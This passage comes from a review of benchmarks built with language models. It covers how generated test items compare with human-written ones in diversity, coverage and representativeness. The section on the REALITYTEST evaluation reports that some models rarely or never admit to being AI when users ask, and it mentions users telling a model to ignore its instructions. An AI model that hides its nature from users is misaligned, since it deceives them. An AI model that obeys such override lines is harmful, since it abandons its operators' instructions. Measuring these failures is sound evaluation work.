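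DataMorgana is the only one of these systems with an explicit setting for the expected proportions of different types of users and questions. The setting can control how representative the items are on those features if the proportions come from records of real use. If the builder guesses them, the items will match the guess, whether or not it reflects real use.

The program draws each feature separately, so it can produce the wrong mix of combinations even when the probabilities for each feature are correct. Suppose half of the support desk's messages come from businesses and half are very short, but all the short ones come from private customers. Separate draws would make a quarter of the items short messages from businesses, which the desk never receives. A builder could avoid this by defining combined types such as "private customer, short message". The program can also combine features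 that conflict, such as a style of phrasing that calls for a concise, direct question and an instruction to begin with background. The early version described in the paper doesn't check for such conflicts.

DataMorgana takes its topics from the documents, so its questions can cover what users will ask about only if the collection does. It also needs a rule for how many questions to draw from each document, and real users may ask about a few popular pages far more often than the rest.

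### Source documents

*YourBench* (2025) relies more heavily on documents to vary its items. It splits each document into passages and gives a language model a summary of the whole document, along with either one passage or several from different places. The model writes questions and answers, and quotes the text that supports each answer. A program checks those quotations against the passage. Several models work from the same passages, and the system pools their questions and answers.

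Generating questions from every passage helps control how well they cover the documents, but it can't identify topics the documents leave out. The mix of questions also depends on how much the model finds to ask about in each passage. If the support desk used its help pages as sources, a long page on refund rules could produce dozens of questions even if customers rarely asked about those rules.

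The developers compared 26 models as question writers. Twenty trained annotators judged a sample of 2,000 questions, three to each question. A question was valid if it was clear, sensible and answerable from the source. The diversity score combined the average distance between questions with how evenly they were spread over clusters of similar questions, rescaled to the range across models.

| Question writer | Valid questions | Diversity score |
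|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | 96% | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 0.93 |

Of the four models, o3 mini had the highest share of valid questions but the lowest diversity, while Qwen2.5 32B had the highest diversity but the lowest share of valid questions. The developers suggest that o3 mini kept to routine questions about easily identified facts. With about 77 questions per model, the 15-point gap in validity between these two models is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 90% and 91% is too small to be meaningful.

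Faulty questions could cause part of this trade-off. A question that needs outside knowledge or makes no sense in context may lie far from the others, which would raise the diversity score. Measuring diversity among only the valid questions would test this. DeepSeek V3 scored well on both, so a builder doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other.

Pooling questions from several models may add less variety than a builder expects. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different models' answers to the same request, and warned that combining models may not give real diversity. But Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of about 0.7 between answers with different ideas, so a score near 0.71 is not evidence of repetition. A builder can check whether pooling helps by counting how many new topics each extra model adds.

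*YourBench* also recreated seven MMLU subjects from a few Wikipedia pages each. Models ranked in the same order by average score on the original and generated questions, but across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation was only 0.30. Some of this mismatch may arise only because the generated questions were harder in some subjects than in others. Still, a matching overall order is weak evidence that the new questions cover the same parts of each subject.

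### Quotas for topics

A more direct way to ensure coverage is to require a certain number of items on each topic. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used such quotas to compare language models as benchmark designers. It began with four existing benchmarks, in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts, and extracted a list of topics and typical terms from each. Six models, or eight for the English computer science test, then wrote items to fill quotas for topic, format, difficulty and deliberate trickiness. After each batch, the program counted the missing items and requested more.

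The models wrote 16,669 items in nine variants that differed in subject, language and use of images. A panel of at least ten models answered the items. Automatic checks and a language model then removed items with problems such as ambiguity or a wrong answer key, leaving 14,893.

Quotas can help a generator cover the listed topics, provided the items match their labels. In BenchBench, the model that writes an item also labels its topic, so a mislabelled item could fill a quota without testing the topic. The topic lists also come from existing benchmarks, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the lists inherit those benchmarks' gaps. For example, a list taken from the support desk's billing set would give quotas for different billing problems but none for cancellations.

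A set can meet its quotas and still not match real use. Equal quotas for billing, faults and cancellations would recreate the desk's equal set, on which the worse model scores higher. The desk could instead set quotas of 70, 25 and 5%, but only because it knows those shares from its log. Quotas also leave diversity within each topic to the writer, since 70 copies of one billing message would fill a quota of 70.

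Filtering can leave a benchmark short of quotas that the generator had met. BenchBench fills its quotas before the final checks, which removed some kinds of item much more often than others.

| Kind of item | Written | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest of five levels | 2,272 | 2,174 | 96% |
| Hardest of five levels | 1,554 | 1,244 | 80% |
| Standard | 12,620 | 11,597 | 92% |
| Deliberately tricky | 4,038 | 3,289 | 81% |
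| Multiple choice, one answer | 10,324 | 9,708 | 94% |
| Structured answer | 1,439 | 1,094 | 76% |

Faulty items should be removed, but the remaining set is easier and has a larger share of multiple-choice questions than the set the models wrote. Filtering could also change the mix of topics if models make more mistakes on some topics than on others. A builder should therefore count the items of each kind again after filtering and replace what is missing.

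GPT-5 mini was the best designer overall. The checks removed 3.5% of its items, and the rest had the highest average discrimination, 0.301. For Qwen3-Next, the figures were 14.1% and 0.189. Across the six designers that worked on every variant, those with higher removal rates tended to have lower discrimination (correlation −0.62). Without GPT-5 mini, the correlation is −0.15, so the pattern depends mostly on that one model.

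BenchBench gave every designer the same topics and quotas, so it is a fair test of how well models write items to a plan, but not of whether they would choose a good plan. Choosing the plan is the harder part of achieving coverage and representativeness.

### Removing near-duplicates

Even with varied instructions, a model can write the same question twice. *FAB-Bench* (2026), a generator for questions about semiconductor manufacturing, checks each new question for similarity to earlier ones. After more than two failures, it adds an instruction to try a style from a rotating list. After the models have finished, *YourBench* groups questions whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.9 and keeps one from each group.

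With the embeddings that Schaeffer and colleagues used, a similarity threshold of 0.8 would have treated a fifth to a third of pairs with different ideas as duplicates. A higher threshold reduces these errors but leaves more reworded copies in the set. The right value depends on the embedding model and the kind of item, so a builder needs to read some pairs just above and below the threshold. Grouping can also put two clearly different questions together because both resemble a third.

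Removing duplicates makes a set of generated items more varied, but it can skew the mix of topics. Suppose a model writes 100 support messages in the right proportions, with 70 about billing, and 40 of those 70 are near-copies of one another. Keeping only one of the 40 leaves 31 billing messages out of 61, so billing's share falls from 70% to 51%.

*YourBench* compensates by weighting each remaining question by the size of its group. Here, one billing message would have a weight of 40 and the other 60 messages a weight of 1 each. This restores billing's share to 70%, but one message now accounts for 40% of the score, so the effective sample size is only about 6 (100²/1,660). The weights also reflect how often models wrote a question, which may be unrelated to how often customers ask it. Replacing the 39 deleted copies with new, distinct billing messages would restore the proportions without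 relying so heavily on one item.

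## How generated items compare with human-written ones

Attributes, quotas and duplicate checks can steer what a language model writes, but a benchmark builder also needs to know how the generated items compare with human-written ones. To compare the two, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of CondaQA and DROP, two human-written reading tests, from the same Wikipedia passages as the originals.

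### Two reading tests and their generated versions

CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation. In one passage, a man called Parsons loses all his possessions in a fire except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar after the fire. The test repeats the question with three edited versions of the passage. One edit words the negation differently, one changes what it covers (so that the guitar burns too), and one removes it. The four passages form a bundle, which a model passes only if it answers correctly for all four. DROP questions require steps such as adding or sorting numbers from the passage.

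The instructions that the original human writers followed worked badly as prompts, so Gill and colleagues split the task into steps. They had GPT-4 Turbo write eight questions for each passage, then used further calls to the model to filter them. One of the researchers checked about a hundred questions for each test against the original guidelines and judged 73% of the CondaQA questions and 89% of the DROP questions valid.

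Sixteen language-processing researchers compared generated and human-written items, presented in a random order. They rated 65% of the generated CondaQA questions as valid and 58% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%. Each group had only 31 or 32 questions, so the gap is two questions for CondaQA and one for DROP.

Across all 188 comparisons of questions and edits, the researchers chose the generated item about 56 times and the human one about 50 times, and the rest were ties. (These counts assume that 20.0% in one row of the published percentages is a misprint for 29.0%, because the row adds up to only 91%.) Gill and colleagues report that the researchers often preferred the generated items. This preference looks stronger among generated items that both the researcher and one of the authors considered valid, but that comparison drops faulty generated items and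 keeps faulty human ones. The safest conclusion is that the generated items followed the guidelines about as well as the human ones.

Five models from 2024 or January 2025 then took both versions, so the scores are weak evidence about today's models. The generated versions included only items that one author judged valid and for which at least two of three paid annotators agreed on the answer. The DROP scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the answer key.

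| Model | CondaQA questions, human | CondaQA questions, generated | CondaQA bundles, human | CondaQA bundles, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
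| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model scored higher on the generated questions, although Llama's score on CondaQA was only 0.4 points higher. On whole CondaQA bundles, the three OpenAI models did better on the generated version and the other two did worse.

The DROP columns exaggerate the difference in difficulty. The human sample consisted of questions for which earlier researchers had also written a variant with an extra reasoning step, and the sampled questions were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on a larger sample of 1,000 human DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. Using larger human sets also shrinks the gap from 17 points to 7 for o3-mini and from 24 to 4 for Llama. On CondaQA, o3-mini and Llama scored about the same on the human sample as on the full set, so that sample doesn't have this problem. Generated items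 were therefore easier in this study, but on DROP probably by only a few points.

Two of the study's figures are relevant to diversity, coverage and representativeness, although it did not measure these properties. In the generated DROP questions, 96.6% of the answers were numbers, compared with 61.6% in the original test set, so very few generated questions were about names, dates or events. The generated questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 for the human-written ones.

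### Why rankings agree in one study and change in another

The models ranked differently on the generated CondaQA questions than on the human-written ones. GPT-4o moved from last place to first, and Llama from first to third. On bundles, Llama fell from first to last. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated benchmarks can't reliably replace human-written ones, even for ranking models. But Yuan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.967 between models' scores on BenchMaker's items and their scores on MMLU-Pro.

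Gill and colleagues' DROP results are much closer to BenchMaker's. The five models ranked in the same order on the generated and human-written versions of DROP, and the correlation between their scores, calculated from the table above, is 0.94. For CondaQA questions, the correlation is −0.03, even though the generator and the five models were the same and the procedure was similar.

One explanation is how far apart the models are. Suppose a model's score on each version of a test is its ability plus a deviation particular to that version, and these deviations have a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of *s*, the expected correlation between the two versions is

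*s*² / (*s*² + 9).

The correlation is 0.96 when *s* = 15 points but 0.50 when *s* = 3, even though the two versions' scores for each model differ by the same amount in both cases. BenchMaker's 12 models were far apart in ability. The five models' scores on the human questions spanned 24 points on DROP but only 11 on CondaQA.

The generated CondaQA set was also small, with 59 questions. The models answered between about 45 and 50 of them correctly, so roughly five questions separated first place from last. BenchMaker, by comparison, wrote 500 items per subject. Llama's fall on bundles, from 9 points ahead of o3-mini to 16 points behind, is harder to attribute to chance. But with about 44 bundles in each version, the standard error of that 25-point swing could be as high as 15 points, and the swing stands out partly because it is the largest of many possible comparisons.

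The task could matter too. Almost any set of reasonable questions on MMLU-Pro's many subjects would probably rank the models by general ability. Negation is a narrower skill, and models that are equally strong overall may differ in how well they handle it.

Finally, the two studies use different standards of agreement. A correlation across 12 models hardly changes if two closely matched models swap places, but a company choosing between those two would buy a different one. Yuan and colleagues' result supports using generated items to separate weak models from strong ones, but gives much less support for using them to choose among the top models.

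### Diversity

Models tend to write less varied items than people do when both write freely for the same purpose. The best evidence from an actual benchmark comes from *REALITYTEST* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user tries to find out.

The researchers surveyed 503 people in the UK and read 50 Reddit threads to learn when people had been unsure whether they were dealing with a machine. They turned these situations into short scenarios, such as a chat with a bank or a message from a charity that might be a scam. They then asked 784 people from 49 countries what they would say next if they wanted to find out whether they were talking to a human. The participants typed or spoke 3,152 replies in five languages.

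Only 31% of the replies were direct questions such as "Are you an AI?" Another 18% were questions about the other party's life or background, such as whether they were married, and 11% were requests for something a machine might be unable to do, such as a video call. About 3% were attempts to exploit a known weakness of AI systems, such as telling the other party to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe. The remaining 37% did not test the other party's identity. In those replies, some people carried on with the conversation, and others ended it or questioned whether the organisation was genuine.

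The researchers compared these replies with 100 machine-written queries, 80 by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20 from an earlier evaluation. They drew 10,000 random samples of 100 human queries and calculated the mean cosine distance between pairs of queries in each set. The mean distance averaged 0.85 across the human samples and was 0.53 for the machine-written set. No human sample had a mean distance as low as the machine-written set's.

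Several features of this comparison could widen the gap. Replies that didn't ask about identity lie far from the others, so they raise the human score without adding ways of asking. They don't fully explain the gap, because the human score was still 0.78 for direct questions alone. The participants also responded to many different scenarios, and the scenario had more influence on how they asked than their language or background did. A fairer test would give a model the same scenarios one at a time. The researchers mapped the queries using English translations, but they don't say whether they also used translations to calculate distances. If they didn't, differences between languages would count as differences in meaning.

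Mean pairwise distance hides clusters of near-copies, so a Vendi score or a count of distinct strategies would be more convincing. A sample of 100 queries, mostly from one model, can't show what other models or better prompts would produce.

*REALITYTEST* also shows why varied wording can affect a score. The researchers asked 17 text models and 6 speech models the direct questions, then estimated how much each factor contributed to whether a model disclosed that it was AI.

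| Source of variation in disclosure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing of the question | 26% | 37% |
| Which model answered | 18% | 10% |
| Type of scenario | 16% | 13% |
| Version of the scenario | 6% | 4% |
| Language | 1% | 3% |
| Unexplained | 34% | 34% |

Phrasing affected disclosure rates more than the choice of model did, even though every question was direct and the text models' rates ranged from 8% to 92%. A single model's rate could vary by about 50 percentage points between phrasings, so a benchmark with only a few phrasings could give a badly wrong rate, however many times it repeated them. The share of variation due to the model depends on which models the researchers chose, and would be smaller if the models were similar.

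The researchers did not test the models on the 100 machine-written queries, so these results don't show that machine-written questions give the wrong disclosure rate. Those queries could be too similar to one another and still produce an average disclosure rate close to that of the human-written ones. The researchers also limited the main results to direct questions, leaving out 69% of the replies, because failing to answer a direct question honestly is the clearest kind of failure. In a smaller analysis of all the replies, when people in social media scenarios asked about a model's personal life, Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was AI 61% of the time, while three other models never did.

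Research on essays suggests that much of the difference can lie in style. Su and colleagues demonstrated their *emb-diversity* tool by comparing 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same set of topics. They measured each collection's diversity twice, once with an embedding model that represents meaning and once with one that represents writing style.

| Measure | Meaning, human | Meaning, machine | Style, human | Style, machine |
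|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendi score | 89.0 | 83.8 | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The machine essays were nearly as varied in meaning as the human ones but much more uniform in style. (The meaning and style scores come from different embedding models, so they aren't comparable with each other.) The diversity in meaning was probably similar because both groups wrote about the same topics. A builder who assigns topics to a model can likewise get a set that varies in subject but has one recognisable style. If real customers write in fragments, make spelling mistakes or lose their temper, such a set would miss a source of difficulty that a list of topics wouldn't reveal.

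Generated texts can be this uniform even when each one has a varied vocabulary. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, collected 120 essays from four ChatGPT models and 240 from people, all on whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation. The ChatGPT essays scored higher on all six measures of lexical diversity, including the number of different words and how far apart repeated words were. But each measure describes a single essay, so a hundred copies of one essay with a rich vocabulary would have the same high average score as the original.

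Starting from real texts may avoid much of the loss of diversity. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used a language model to rewrite the texts in an existing dataset to remove toxic language. The rewritten set was slightly more diverse than the original. It was also much more diverse than a set of conversations that a model had generated without source texts, but the size of that difference isn't meaningful because the two sets contained different kinds of text. Rewriting probably preserved diversity because each real text had its own subject and situation, and the model changed only the wording.

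### Coverage

Neither generated nor human-written items have a clear advantage in coverage. A generated set can be less diverse than a human-written one and still mention more parts of the subject.

Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found this pattern in an online survey about drones. One open question asked how drone operators should handle people's data. The researchers suspected that 46 of the 199 participants in their main analysis had used a language model, because they had either copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer into every open question, or admitted using a model. Two researchers coded the themes in each answer.

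| Answers | Median number of themes | Median length | Mean cosine similarity within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected machine-written | 4 | 31 words | 0.535 |
| Others | 1 | 12 words | 0.347 |

The suspected machine answers named more themes than the other answers but resembled one another more. Deletion of the data made up 11% of their themes, compared with 30% in the other answers, so a company that relied on the suspected machine answers would underestimate how much people cared about deletion.

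Suppose there are five possible themes and ten people each name one. Four name deletion, three consent and three security, so together they cover 60% of the themes. Ten machine-generated answers each include deletion, consent, security and limits on sharing, so they cover 80%. But all ten include the same themes, so their diversity of themes is zero, whereas 33 of the 45 pairs of human answers differ. If the machine-generated answers were test items that each required all four themes, ten of them could add little more information than one.

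Xu and Malkin counted themes per answer, so their figures don't show which group covered more themes overall. Many people who each name one theme can together cover more themes than a smaller group who all give the same long list. The similarity scores are also uncertain, because nobody confirmed who had used a model. Of the 46 suspected answers, 41 came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordination. Some of the uniformity could therefore come from connected accounts. Some could also come from the greater length of the answers.

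Models also differ in which parts of a subject their questions cover. In *Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions*, Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues (2026) had five models write questions that a structured database of knowledge should be able to answer. Each model received the same descriptions of five projects, including a museum collection and a treatment system for depression. No model captured all the requirements, so the researchers recommend combining models and having people review the results. They compared the models mainly with one another, so a requirement that all five missed could go unnoticed.

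None of these studies mapped equal numbers of human and generated items onto the same independent list of topics, which would be needed to settle the question for a benchmark. A model given a good list of topics can probably write something for every entry more cheaply than people can, which would give generated items an advantage in coverage. But that advantage would come from the list, which people could also use.

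### Representativeness

Generated items are weakest on representativeness, but items written by people can be unrepresentative too. Paid workers who invent questions about a passage may not ask what a customer with a problem to solve would ask. The fairest comparison is therefore between generated items and queries from real use.

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, made this comparison with two assistants that answer questions from company documents. One had 94 real questions about a software product and the other had 99 about sales. The researchers also used samples of 100 questions from two public benchmarks, SQuAD and ASQA. For each of the four collections, GPT-4o wrote 100 questions from a random selection of documents.

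The real users' questions were often general or vague, such as "What is a query in data connection?" The generated ones were more specific and technical. SQuAD was an exception, because its human writers asked narrow questions whose answers they could copy from the passage. The assistants consistently did worse on the human questions. For most human sets, retrieving one section of a document gave poorer results than retrieving several, but for generated questions one section was usually enough. This makes sense, because GPT-4o wrote each question from a single document, whereas a real user doesn't know how the company has divided its information.

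The generated questions still ranked some systems in a similar order to the human-written ones. When the researchers varied how many sections an assistant retrieved, the average Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.84 on the measure that agreed best and 0.67 on two others. When they varied the language model that wrote the answers, the correlation was much lower and sometimes negative. They suggest that the two sets of questions differed too much in kind and that the generated benchmark's style favoured certain models.

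These correlations are rough because they are based on only four retrieval settings and five language models. Retrieving more text usually helped, so the settings also had a fairly obvious order, which made the two benchmarks likely to rank them similarly. The study probably understates the difference between generated questions and raw traffic, because an expert had removed real questions that seemed irrelevant or didn't make sense. For the sales assistant, the generated questions came from only 20 of 29,987 documents, and the method didn't select the documents that staff asked about most.

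A similar pattern appears in web search. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) analyses 51 real queries and 31 generated ones from a 2023 search competition. GPT-4 wrote 18 of the generated queries, and T5, an older language model, wrote the other 13. From the paper's word counts, the real queries averaged about six words and the generated ones about nine. Search systems generally scored higher on the generated queries, but their rankings on the two sets were moderately to highly correlated.

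Generated questions were longer than human ones in web search and shorter in CondaQA. A model may write questions of medium length unless the prompt asks for something else, which could explain both differences. Van Elburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's questions were about the same length in all four of their collections, even though the human questions about sales were longer than those in the other three.

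Rahmani and colleagues also report that the generated test favoured search systems built on the same model that had helped create it. GPT-4 also judged which search results were relevant, and in a regression, its judgements gave GPT-based systems slightly higher scores on one of two metrics. The regression did not test whether GPT-4's queries favoured those systems, and the only evidence for that is a comparison of scores on 18 queries. In Gill and colleagues' study, only the three OpenAI models gained on CondaQA bundles written by an OpenAI model, but DROP shows no such pattern. A bias towards models related to the generator is plausible, but these studies don't establish how large it is. Benchmark builders can reduce the risk by using models from several companies to write the items.

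*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of emotions in customer service conversations, warns that generated data contains too many probable cases and too few improbable ones. The warning comes from its review of other research, and it did not measure the size of the distortion.

Collecting items from people doesn't guarantee the right proportions either. In *REALITYTEST*'s UK survey, 90% of the situations in which people had been unsure whether they were talking to a machine involved customer service. The researchers deliberately overrepresented rarer and riskier situations, such as scams and dating. People asked directly less often in those situations, so the real-life share of direct questions may well be higher than 31%. The participants were also responding to imagined situations in which they had been told to find out whether they were talking to a machine, and most used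 AI every day. Their replies are better evidence of the range of things people might say than of how often they say each one.

In at least one study, several kinds of search system performed similarly on generated and original queries. *DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) concerns "tip-of-the-tongue" searches, in which someone vaguely describes something they half-remember. The team took the Wikipedia articles that answered 100 queries from the competition's official set and had language models write new queries for the same articles. The one exception to the similar results was a system based on embeddings, which was significantly more likely to include the right article in its first thousand results when it used the original queries.

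This is evidence that a model can imitate a vague style when the prompt calls for it. It is weaker evidence about the mix of topics, because the team took the articles from the official queries, so both sets had the same subjects. It applies to human queries only to the extent that people wrote the official ones. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) uses a stricter check. It compares how a wide range of search systems ranked on real questions, collected from community websites in Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English, with how they ranked on generated queries. Even this check can't show that the two sets cover the same topics.

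A support desk could apply the same idea by drawing real requests at random from its log and having a model write a new message for each. The set would then match the desk's real mix of topics, apart from sampling error, and the model would supply only the wording. Without the log, the model's output would also determine which topics appear and how often, and none of these comparisons gives a reason to trust that this mix would match what customers ask about.
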